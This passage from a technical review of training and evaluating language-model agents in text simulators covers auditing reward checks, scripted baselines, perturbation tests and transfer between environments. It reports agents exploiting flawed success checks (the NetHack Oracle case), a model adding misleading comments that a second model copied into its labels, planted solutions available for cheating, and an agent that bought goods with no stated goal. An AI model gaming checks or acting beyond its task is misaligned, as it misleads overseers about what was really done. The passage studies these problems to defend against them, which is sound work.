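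The dangers in household simulators are more practical. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gives language-model agents hazardous instructions in AI2-THOR, the 3D simulator behind ALFRED, and the most cautious agent in its main comparison refused only about one in ten. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents on ordinary chores in which a danger arises partway through. It checks whether the agent deals with the danger at the right time, for example by turning off a stove after cooking, because a check of the final state can miss a hazard that has since passed. When asked to reason about safety first, models took better precautions but often completed fewer chores.

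Designers can extend an existing success check to catch some side effects. An ALFWorld goal doesn't specify whether the fridge should be closed afterward, but the simulator records whether it is open, so a program can compare the facts before and after an episode and list every change the task did not call for. The program can only list changes that the simulator represents. In ScienceWorld, a hot object can set a wooden cupboard on fire and warm everything else in the kitchen, so a script can count fires. But an agent can't burn itself on a campfire, and Wang and colleagues caution against treating its actions as safe procedures for students.

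### Auditing a check

An audit can start before training by running agents that should fail. A random agent and an agent that does nothing catch the crudest errors. Scripted agents should then attempt specific tricks, such as guessing between answers, trying every answer in turn, producing the right message on the screen, or picking up a finished item instead of making it. Listing the variables that the check reads helps in writing these scripts, because the auditor can then consider how each variable could have the right value when the agent hasn't done the task. The Oracle check had this weakness because it relied on the displayed symbol. Anyone who knew about hallucination in NetHack could have tested for it by placing a hallucinating character beside a monster.

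Once training is under way, someone has to read successful episodes. If an exploit accounts for 5% of successes, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. The Oracle exploit accounted for almost all successes, so reading a handful would have been enough to find it. That person should also read the shortest and longest successes, and those that lack a step found in every expert solution, such as a cleaning task completed with no `clean` command. Some of these will use legitimate new methods, which the check should continue to accept.

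A second check can cover every episode if it uses different information from the first. For a Minecraft tool, it could count crafting events while the first check reads the inventory. For a conductivity task, it could test whether the agent connected the substance in a complete circuit before answering. The training log should include the share of successes that fail the second check, alongside the success rate. The second check should not be part of the reward, because an agent trained on both may learn to satisfy both, leaving the auditor with no independent measure.

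If the second check is a language model, it should see the simulator's record, not the agent's account of what it did. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that listed impressive skills, and the second copied those skills into its labels even when the code was trivial. The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

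Designers can test an audit by planting a flaw. They add a known loophole to a copy of the environment, train an agent there until it uses the loophole, and give a mix of real and false successes to the people or programs that check for exploits. If the checkers miss the planted exploit, they will probably miss an accidental one that is about as hard to detect. None of these steps will flag shortcuts that really complete the task, and finding those requires different tests.

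The audit needs repeating after a sudden rise in the success rate and after any change that could let the agent do something new, such as a larger model, a longer step limit, a new intermediate reward or different commands. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, had altered NetHack's controls so that their agent could eat the items it carried. After repairing a check, it is safest to discard the stored false successes and resume from weights saved before the exploit appeared, because a later version of the Oracle agent, for instance, would still spend thousands of turns waiting for a yellow mold.

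## Testing what a high success rate shows

An agent can do exactly what the designer asked and still lack the ability the task was meant to test. Researchers usually take a high ALFWorld score as a sign that the agent reads what the simulator prints, notices the object it needs and keeps track of what its commands have done. Chen and Chen tested how much of this an agent has to do to succeed in ALFWorld.

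### A script that solves ALFWorld

Their script, Patrol, contains no language model. It uses the training games to count how often each type of object lies in each type of furniture, then searches a new room starting with the most frequent location. At each stop, it opens whatever is closed and checks only whether the target object is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence of commands for the task type, such as take, clean and put.

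| Policy | Seen games | Average steps | Unseen games | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld's own scripted expert | 83.6% | | 90.3% | |
| Patrol, reading observations | 98.6% | 11.4 | 100% | 9.7 |
| Patrol, reading only the admissible-action list | 97.1% | 11.9 | 100% | 9.7 |
| GiGPO-7B, a trained agent | 97.1% | | 91.8% | |

GiGPO-7B is the seven-billion-parameter agent that Feng and colleagues trained by comparing actions taken in the same state. On the unseen games it does slightly better than ALFWorld's expert, which can look up hidden facts about the room. This result is less impressive given that Patrol solves all 134. When Patrol reads observations, it fails only two of the seen games, both because of odd layouts. In one, the ladle is on a dining table that Patrol would search only after 27 cabinets.

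People wrote Patrol's command sequences, whereas GiGPO-7B had to learn them, starting from a model that solved 18.7% of the unseen games. Training clearly taught it something, but an agent can get a perfect score by recognising the target's name, searching in a sensible order and knowing the steps for six types of task, without ever checking whether a command worked. Chen and Chen add that the search order works because ALFWorld's rooms resemble each other, so a script for a less regular benchmark would be a weaker baseline.

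### How the action list reveals the state

Patrol can ignore the observations because the admissible-action list includes a `take` command only for objects that are there. In a prompt printed by Feng and colleagues, the agent needs a mug. The observation names seven objects, none of them a mug, and the list has a `take` command for each of those seven and no others. Patrol could therefore search the list for "take mug" to find out whether there is a mug at this stop, which is all it needs to know there.

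Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) had already pointed out this leak in text adventures in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*. If the list of valid commands includes unlocking a box, it reveals that there is a locked box. The ALFWorld prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) still includes a list of valid commands.

Yao and colleagues also tested how much a text-game agent needs to understand. Their agent was a small network that estimated the value of each valid command. In one version, they replaced every observation and command with an arbitrary code, so two sentences that differed by a single word had unrelated codes. Across 12 games, the agent averaged 25% of the maximum score with codes and 21% with ordinary text, so it did not need to know what the words meant. The codes lowered its final score only in Zork I. The agent did need to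 tell situations apart, since reducing each observation to the name of the location cut the average to 12%.

That agent trained and played in the same game, so it could memorise which command worked for each code. Training with codes in Zork I gave it no early advantage in Zork III. ALFWorld's unseen rooms make memorising harder, and an agent there must at least match a word in the task, such as "bowl", to the same word in its input. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) also qualifies the 2021 result, finding that the value of language understanding depends on which challenge a game poses.

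### The LOOKOUT tests

Chen and Chen designed LOOKOUT to find out what information trained agents read. Its tests interfere with that information in different ways. Removing the action list entirely would not work because the agents also depend on it for object names. The table gives success rates on the unseen games for four released agents and one untrained model, all based on Qwen2.5.

| Agent | Normal | No observations | Decoy list | No observations and decoy list | Silent failures | True hint | False hint |
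|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Untrained, 7B | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| GiGPO, 7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

The first test empties every observation in the prompt but keeps the true action list. GiGPO-7B still solves 100 of the 134 games, down from 123 normally. The GRPO agent of the same size loses more than two thirds of its successes, so it relies more on its observations, even though its normal score is lower. The normal success rates alone don't show this difference. Only one agent per method has been released, so the difference may not come from the methods themselves.

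The decoy test keeps the observations but adds false entries to the command list. At every piece of furniture, the list includes a `take` command for each object of the target type, wherever the object really is. The version of Patrol that reads only the list drops from 100% to 18.7%, while the version that reads observations still solves every game. GiGPO-7B drops to 83.6%. It can therefore solve most games using either the observations or the list, but with no observations and a decoy list it solves only 23.9%. Even then it has some information, because a successful `take` changes the commands on later lists.

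In the silent-failure test, each command that should move or change an object has a 30% chance of failing. When a command fails, the room stays the same and the simulator prints "Nothing happens." The observation-reading Patrol never checks for this, so its success rate falls to 33.6%. That is close to the rate expected if taking, cleaning and placing an object must all work the first time, since $0.7^3 = 0.34$. Adding a rule to repeat any command that gets this reply brings Patrol back to 100% and adds fewer than two steps per episode.

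GiGPO-7B repeated a command that had silently failed in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games because it recovered later, when the next command it needed was unavailable. This late recovery added 7.4 steps per episode.

The last full-episode test adds a sentence to the task naming a place where the target is or one where it isn't. GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in every unseen game, which is a reasonable response to a hint. False hints lowered its success rate by 26.9 points. A wasted trip should use only a step or two out of 50, so the model probably often failed to resume a normal search afterwards.

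### Changing one detail at a time

LOOKOUT also includes tests of single decisions. Chen and Chen took 1,376 moments from the expert's successful episodes and edited each so that a different command became correct. They added the target object to a place that lacked it, removed it from a place that had it, replaced a success message with "Nothing happens.", or described a closed container as open and empty. They made each edit in the observation, in the action list or in both, and measured the agent's responsiveness,

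$$R_e = \sigma_e\big[\pi(A_e \mid x^e) - \pi(A_e \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x^e$ is the edited one, and $A_e$ is the action whose correctness changes. The sign $\sigma_e$ is $+1$ if the edit should make that action more likely and $-1$ if it should make it less likely. Suppose an agent tries to take a bowl 95% of the time when it is visible and 20% of the time after an edit removes it. Its responsiveness is 0.75, while an agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

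| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | Success message replaced in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| GiGPO, 7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The larger GiGPO agent follows the observation more than the list, and the smaller one does the opposite. The first two columns mainly show which source an agent follows when the two conflict, which never happens in a normal game, because only one source was edited. In the last column, both the observation and the list indicate that the agent's previous command failed, yet three of the four agents almost always carry on as if it had worked.

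Irrelevant edits, such as adding an unrelated object, changed GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as sampling again from the same prompt did, so the model was not just reacting to any change in the text.

These results also suggest how an agent could succeed in ALFWorld despite the template collapse that Wang and colleagues described in *RAGEN-2*. The agent would only need to issue commands that search in a good order and pick out the target.

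### Are the tests fair?

The decoys, false hints and random failures never occurred in training, so an agent may fail these tests because it hasn't practiced them. Chen and Chen acknowledge this. But unfamiliar prompts can't explain why GiGPO-7B still solves 74.6% of games without observations, since unfamiliarity would only lower its score. Patrol's perfect score doesn't depend on any agent's training either. The objection applies to the tests where agents did badly, especially the silent failures.

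In normal ALFWorld games, immediately repeating a command that got the reply "Nothing happens." is pointless. *State-OPD* (2026) gives an example in which two agents have the task "put two cd in drawer". Each picks up one CD, tries to take a second and gets this reply. One keeps trying until the turn limit, while the other changes its plan and succeeds in six turns. GiGPO-7B's tendency not to repeat a failed command may therefore help in normal games but hurt in the silent-failure test. The action list in the test does offer a clue, though, because a command that failed silently is still on it, whereas an impossible command is not.

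Agents also repeat failed commands when repetition is useless. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, retrained the smaller GiGPO agent and examined its commands in 128 episodes in seen rooms. Only 37 commands (2%) were invalid, but 19 of these exactly repeated a command that had already failed in the same episode. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of small agents' failed actions were exact repeats. Telling the agents not to repeat themselves didn't help, but blocking the failed commands cut the rate to 8%. These results make it less likely that agents follow a sensible rule about when to retry, although the evidence comes from models other than GiGPO-7B.

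Chen and Chen propose a control, which is to fine-tune an agent on perturbed games and test it again. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) used the same logic for language tests and describes three possible outcomes:

- The agent improves on the perturbed games and keeps its normal score. Its original training was not varied enough.
- The agent barely improves on the perturbed games. The model has a more basic weakness.
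- The agent's normal score falls. The perturbed games teach something that conflicts with the ordinary ones.

The third outcome is plausible for silent failures because the agent should retry after "Nothing happens." in one kind of game but make a new plan in the other. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) studied models that answer questions about tables and found that extra training on altered examples improved results on similar examples but lowered them on the original tests.

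The control also needs a second agent that gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary games, to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of more training. At least one kind of perturbation should appear only in the final test. Otherwise an agent trained on decoys could pass by learning to ignore the list, without getting better at noticing failed commands. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trains agents in deliberately unreliable environments and describes this kind of training as largely unexplored. Even if the control showed that practice fixes the problem, GiGPO-7B's normal score would still not be evidence that the agent tracks the results of its commands.

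Changing the reward may also help. Dupty and colleagues subtracted 1/40 of the success reward whenever a step produced an observation the agent had already seen in that episode, so every "Nothing happens." after the first was penalized. After 100 training steps with PPO, the penalty raised success in unseen rooms from 34.4% to 52.3% and reduced the share of repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6%. These figures come from one training run with the penalty and one without.

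### Agents that ignore the task or a solution in view

Agents can ignore the task as well as the simulator's replies. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task with "xxxx" at 150 points in ALFWorld episodes and told models that they could ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses, and Qwen3-8B in 98.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the recent history suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but 28.9% of the time when the next step was unclear.

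Some of these actions, such as opening a safe, are harmless because they commit the agent to very little, but others are not. In WebShop, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, but it had just clicked "grey", so it guessed that the user wanted grey curtains and bought them.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the original tasks with different, complete ones for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models chose that action more often as supervised training went on. One trained model correctly restated its new task, to put two cellphones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the one four-billion-parameter model they tried it with. A likely explanation is that a model can usually predict the next command in a demonstration from the recent history, so it can learn to imitate demonstrations without checking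 the task.

Their remedy compares how well the model predicts a recorded response under the correct task and under a similar but wrong one. Training penalizes the model if the correct task's advantage becomes smaller than it was before training. On task types held out of training, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.9% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and from 25.4% to 32.3% in ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the ScienceWorld gain is much larger than that.

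In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would see them in software tasks and in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In AppWorld, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in only 0.5%. On a set of terminal tasks, three models found the solution file in about 80% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37–50%.

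To check whether the agents suspected a trap or considered the file cheating, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning of agents that saw a solution and left it alone. Most of the time, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. The model found no case of suspicion and few in which an agent preferred its own method. gpt-oss-120b could use the solution, since it ran the file 95% of the time when told to.

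This affects how to read the results of Roth and colleagues, who planted hidden solutions in text games. A low rate of cheating may partly reflect inattention, and a more observant model might cheat more. A model can also take in the information without using it in its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found signs of this in text-based grid worlds, where some failures seemed to come from how agents turned what they knew into action.

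### A reporting checklist

A published success rate is much easier to interpret with four additions. Chen and Chen recommend the first two.

1. **A scripted baseline.** The script should use only regularities from the training tasks and play the same test games under the same step limit. On ALFWorld's unseen games, Patrol sets this baseline at 100%.

2. **A score with the interface perturbed.** For ALFWorld, this means at least a test without observations, a test with a decoy list and a test with both. The whole of LOOKOUT takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one GPU. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies a similar approach to ten models in other agent tasks. The report should also state what help the program around the model provides. In *RLiD* (2026), automatically listing the places an agent had and hadn't visited raised success on the 134 unseen games from 91.8% to 97.8%.

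3. **Several training seeds and several test runs.** Feng and colleagues report 86.1% for the smaller GiGPO agent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three training runs. A rerun in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached 85.5%, while the released copy that Chen and Chen tested reached 75.7% on seen games and 79.1% on unseen ones. Scores also vary when the weights stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran software agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The small number of ALFWorld games adds further uncertainty. For a score of 91.8% on 134 games, the 95% interval is roughly 86% to 95%.

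4. **The step limit, the split and the number of different games.** *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests only on the 140 seen games and allows 50 steps, while Liu and colleagues allow 30. A shorter limit penalizes agents that notice mistakes late, as GiGPO-7B does after a silent failure. The number of episodes can also overstate the size of a test. Dupty and colleagues' 128 episodes in unseen rooms covered only 74 different games.

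## Measuring performance outside the training environment

LOOKOUT and similar tests change what an agent reads, but the agent is still playing ALFWorld. Someone who wants to use the agent elsewhere also needs to know how it handles distribution shift, a difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets later. An agent that handles one kind of shift may fail at another.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
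|---|---|---|
| New rooms | Furniture and layout | Types of task and commands |
| Harder tasks | The amount of searching or the number of steps | Commands and style of text |
| New wording or action format | Instructions, command names or the list of commands | The world and its tasks |
| Different environment | Almost everything | Only general skills, such as following instructions |

ALFWorld's unseen split changes only the rooms, and performance often drops little, as it did for Embodied Planner-R1. Changing the format can reduce performance far more, as Chen and Chen found when they removed the list of admissible actions.

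### How learning changes what the agent sees

An agent's situations also change during training, even if the environment doesn't. A weak ALFWorld agent spends much of each episode repeating failed commands, while a better one spends more of it carrying the right object to the right place. The chance of reaching a history $h_t$ depends on the agent's choices and the simulator's replies. When we compare an old policy with a new one on the same task, the simulator's part cancels:

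$$\frac{\Pr(h_t \mid \pi_{\text{new}})}{\Pr(h_t \mid \pi_{\text{old}})} = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

If each of ten commands on a route becomes 10% more likely, the agent follows the whole route 2.6 times as often.

Expert demonstrations don't adapt to the mistakes an agent makes. ALFWorld's expert can look up where objects are, so its episodes contain few wrong turns. An agent that copies the expert's choice 98% of the time stays on the expert's route for 30 steps in about 55% of attempts. Once it leaves the route, the demonstrations give it little guidance. Stored episodes from an earlier version of the agent contain mistakes, but often ones the current version no longer makes.

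A critic's estimates also become outdated as the agent improves. If the critic learned that an agent holding a dirty bowl succeeds 40% of the time, and the agent now succeeds 80% of the time, a success has an advantage of +0.6 and a failure −0.4. The average advantage is $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ when it should be 0, so training reinforces almost everything the agent does from that point, whether or not it is useful. One can check for this by collecting new episodes and grouping their states by the critic's estimate. About 40% of the episodes that pass through states rated 40% should end in success.

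The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to choose an action after a given history, but not for changes in how often that history occurs. This is one reason to keep collecting new episodes. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues note that logs from deployed products mostly hold one attempt per task, made by an older policy. Such logs are a poor substitute for a simulator that can run eight new attempts from the same starting state.

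### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Xi and colleagues measured transfer between easy and hard tasks in five environments. Besides ALFWorld, BabyAI, TextCraft and WebShop, they used SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. They sorted tasks by how well the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in eight attempts, then trained models with GRPO on the easy tasks, the hard tasks or both. These are the seven-billion-parameter model's scores on the hard test tasks:

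| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Easy, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

Training only on easy tasks gave 64% to 94% of the improvement from training on hard ones. Much of what the agent learns, such as the command format and how to search, probably applies to both easy and hard tasks. The agent also learns to be brief. Training on easy BabyAI tasks cut the three-billion-parameter model's average episode there from 10.8 turns to 4.2, and from 625 tokens to 161.

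Hard tasks are less useful for training a model that almost never completes them. The smaller model initially scored 2.3% on TextCraft's hard test tasks. If the hard training tasks were similarly difficult, only about 17% of its groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 75% for the larger model. The smaller model did better on the hard test tasks after training on easy tasks (49.4%) than after training on hard ones (42.2%).

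Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. Across the two models and five environments, this order beat the reverse order in nine of ten comparisons and a shuffled order in seven. But the average gain over shuffling was only 0.6 points, so the order matters much less than whether the model can complete some of its training tasks.

### Moving to a different environment

The same study trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table gives the larger model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

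| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
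| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Models improved much less in other environments than in the one they were trained in. Training on ALFWorld raised the smaller model's score there from 13.2% to 91.8%, but raised its average score in the other four environments by only 4.9 points. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores outside the training environment went up.

The average gain depends heavily on which environments are tested. The larger model gained a mean of 3.4 points outside its training environment, but the mean would have been about 1.7 without BabyAI. BabyAI scores rose by 10.6 points on average after training elsewhere, while ALFWorld scores fell by 1.4 and SearchQA scores barely moved. Xi and colleagues suggest that transfer to BabyAI and TextCraft is easier because they need little background knowledge, and that transfer to ALFWorld is hard because it answers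 every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, plausibly because the model learned to write better search queries. In one WebShop example, the untrained model pastes the whole instruction into the search bar and gets irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained model searches for the key details and picks the right item. Training on ALFWorld, which has no search engine, did not teach this skill. On SearchQA, an ALFWorld-trained agent kept sending nearly the same query and repeating its answer.

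Agents can also fail for different reasons outside their training environment. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort failed episodes into eight categories. In WebShop, forgetting or contradicting earlier actions accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments. Because a language model assigned the categories, the size of this increase is less certain than the success rates.

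### When training makes other environments worse

Liu and colleagues found that training in one environment usually lowered success rates in the others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from two starting points. The "WebShop start" had already had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the "warmed-up start" had additional supervised training on episodes from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. From each start, they trained for 150 steps in one environment and tested in the others. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds and the last four saved versions of each run.

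| Start and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebShop start** | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | Near 0 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | Near 0 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | Near 0 |
| **Warmed-up start** | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
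| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Excluding the near-zero ScienceWorld results, 16 of the 18 success rates outside the training environment fell. From the warmed-up start, ALFWorld training caused the largest average loss, at 6.7 points, followed by WebShop (4.7), Sokoban (3.7) and ScienceWorld (2.2). When both starts are counted, ALFWorld ties with WebShop for last place in the study's ranking.

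Realism did not predict which training would transfer. The agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, succeeded in 13.0% of ScienceWorld tasks, while the agent trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 10.0%, even though ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve carrying objects around rooms.

Liu and colleagues instead point to the amount of text the agent has to read and the difficulty of planning. ALFWorld's states averaged 1,572 characters, about half as many as those in the other three environments. They measured planning difficulty by average episode length, counting every failed episode as 50 steps. WebShop averaged 33.9 steps, and the others averaged between 42.0 and 44.0.

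Both measures are rough. The length measure partly reflects how often the agent fails, and it barely distinguishes ALFWorld from Sokoban. Sokoban's states are long partly because they list the coordinates of every fixed wall, 23 of them in one printed example. Four environments are also too few to separate these two properties from the environments' many other differences.

Alternatively, ALFWorld training may have hurt performance elsewhere more simply because the agent learned more in ALFWorld. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained agents longer on Sokoban and ScienceWorld. After 300 steps from the warmed-up start, the Sokoban agent had gained 68.4 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. Its average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's. But its ScienceWorld success fell to 9.7%, which erased its advantage over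 the ALFWorld agent on that test. The ScienceWorld agent also lost some of its lead over the ALFWorld agent, with an average loss elsewhere of 4.0 points after 240 steps.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results differ even on the two environments they share, ALFWorld and WebShop. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by 6.6 and 5.7 points for the two Qwen models but lowered WebShop success by 19.2 and 7.8 points for the two Llama starting checkpoints. The choice of test environments therefore can't fully explain the difference.

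The starting points probably matter a lot. Xi and colleagues began with models that had no previous training in these environments, and the Llama model had almost no success in WebShop before its 20 preliminary steps there. Training in ALFWorld then lowered its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%, which is a loss compared with the model after those preliminary steps but still a gain over the original model.

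WebShop training cut ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8% in an agent that had never trained on ALFWorld, so recent learning doesn't explain every loss. Llama and Qwen may differ in how easily they lose skills, but testing this would require an experiment with both in the same set-up.

The scoring also differs. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, and Xi and colleagues' scores there seem to include it, so an agent's score could rise without the agent completing more tasks. Xi and colleagues also limited every test episode to 20 turns. An agent that has learned to be brief gets more done within that limit, which may account for some of the apparent transfer.

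A transfer result is easier to interpret if it gives separate scores for the original model, the policy just before reinforcement learning and the final policy. Without all three, a reader can't tell whether a skill shown in the new environment came from training or was already present in the original model. If performance fell, the reader also can't tell whether the lost skill was present in the original model or was learned in training before reinforcement learning.

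### Dependence on the prompt format

WebShop performance fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after BabyAI training, possibly because of the prompt format. Of the five environments in that study, only BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and struggled to produce valid commands without it.

The smaller model's results complicate this explanation. After it was trained on BabyAI with the same list, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, but its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The larger model's ALFWorld score rose slightly. If the list was the cause, its effect depended on both the model and the test environment. A direct test would train each model on BabyAI with and without the list, then test the resulting agents on WebShop with and without a list.

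Every environment in the Llama experiments provides a list of actions, so a missing list can't explain the losses, but the lists differ in format. ALFWorld lists complete commands such as `go to drawer 3`, while ScienceWorld lists patterns such as `focus on OBJ` and, separately, the objects that can replace `OBJ`. An agent that has learned to copy whole entries must now combine a pattern with an object. This may have contributed to the ALFWorld agent's fall from 18.0% to 10.0% in ScienceWorld. However, Sokoban and WebShop also list complete actions, and agents trained on them lost less.

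Wording can affect an agent's success even when the room and the goal stay the same. BUTLER, for example, succeeded less often with human-written instructions. To isolate the effect of command names, a tester could rename `take` to `grab` throughout the game and explain the change in the prompt. A large drop in success would mean that the agent's skill depended on the word `take`. Training with several sets of command names might prevent this, and a final test with a set that never appeared in training would show whether it had.

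### Training on several environments

If the target environment is available, an agent can train on it after training on another. Xi and colleagues tested this with the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The model kept most of what it had learned in the first environment, losing an average of two points there after training on the second. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where its score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

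Earlier training rarely helped with the later environment. Only five of the 20 runs beat training on the later environment alone, and the average result was 2.3 points lower. The best case was BabyAI followed by TextCraft, which scored 86.0 against 80.9 for TextCraft alone. The worst was ALFWorld followed by BabyAI, which scored 75.6 against 88.8 for BabyAI alone. The evidence therefore better supports using sequential training to add an environment without losing performance on the previous one than to improve performance on the new one.

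Adding a second training environment could lower scores more in environments outside the pair than in the first environment. After training on TextCraft, the agent scored 38.3 on WebShop, but adding BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. When WebShop was the first training environment, adding BabyAI left the WebShop score almost unchanged, at 86.4. The order of training also affected scores: BabyAI followed by SearchQA gave 40.6 on TextCraft, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first stage, but another possible explanation is that the final stage has the strongest influence on the agent's behavior.

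An agent trained on a random mixture of all five environments scored about as well as agents trained on the five in sequence. Among the sequences tested, the order made little difference to the final results. In the long sequences, agents forgot the most on ALFWorld and SearchQA. Training on a mixture avoids having to choose an order, while training in sequence makes it possible to add an environment later without repeating all the earlier training. These results don't show how the agents would perform in a sixth environment, since all five were used in training.

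### Adding irrelevant text

When the target environment isn't available, one remedy is to add distractions to the training environment. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in a random half of the training episodes, without changing the tasks or rewards. In ALFWorld, a program inserted sentences about extra objects, such as a cracked bowl or a sticky tray. In WebShop it added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban it added descriptions of rubble and doors outside the reachable area.

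| Start and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebShop start** | | | | |
| ALFWorld | | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | | 12.8 → 11.0 | |
| Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | | |
| **Warmed-up start** | | | | |
| ALFWorld | | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | | 13.0 → 13.0 |

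Each entry compares training without and with the extra text. Success outside the training environment rose in 11 of 15 cases, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 2.8 points. The agent ended up better than it had been before reinforcement learning in only one case, where training on WebShop raised ALFWorld success from 21.9% to 25.8%, so the extra text mostly reduced losses. Its effect on performance in the training environment ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of four.

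The extra objects in ALFWorld observations may also teach the agent a bad habit of trusting the action list over the observation. They include bowls, mugs and knives, which can be targets of real tasks, but the added ones don't exist in the simulator and the action list has no `take` commands for them. When the observation mentions one of these objects, the list is the more reliable source. Chen and Chen's decoy test would be a good way to check whether the agent learns this habit. Adding descriptions of something that can't be a task target, such as the wallpaper, would avoid the problem.

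The amount of text needs tuning. Too little had no clear effect, and too much made the tasks hard to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest adding text until success in the training environment drops noticeably, then using less than that.

### Reasoning before each action

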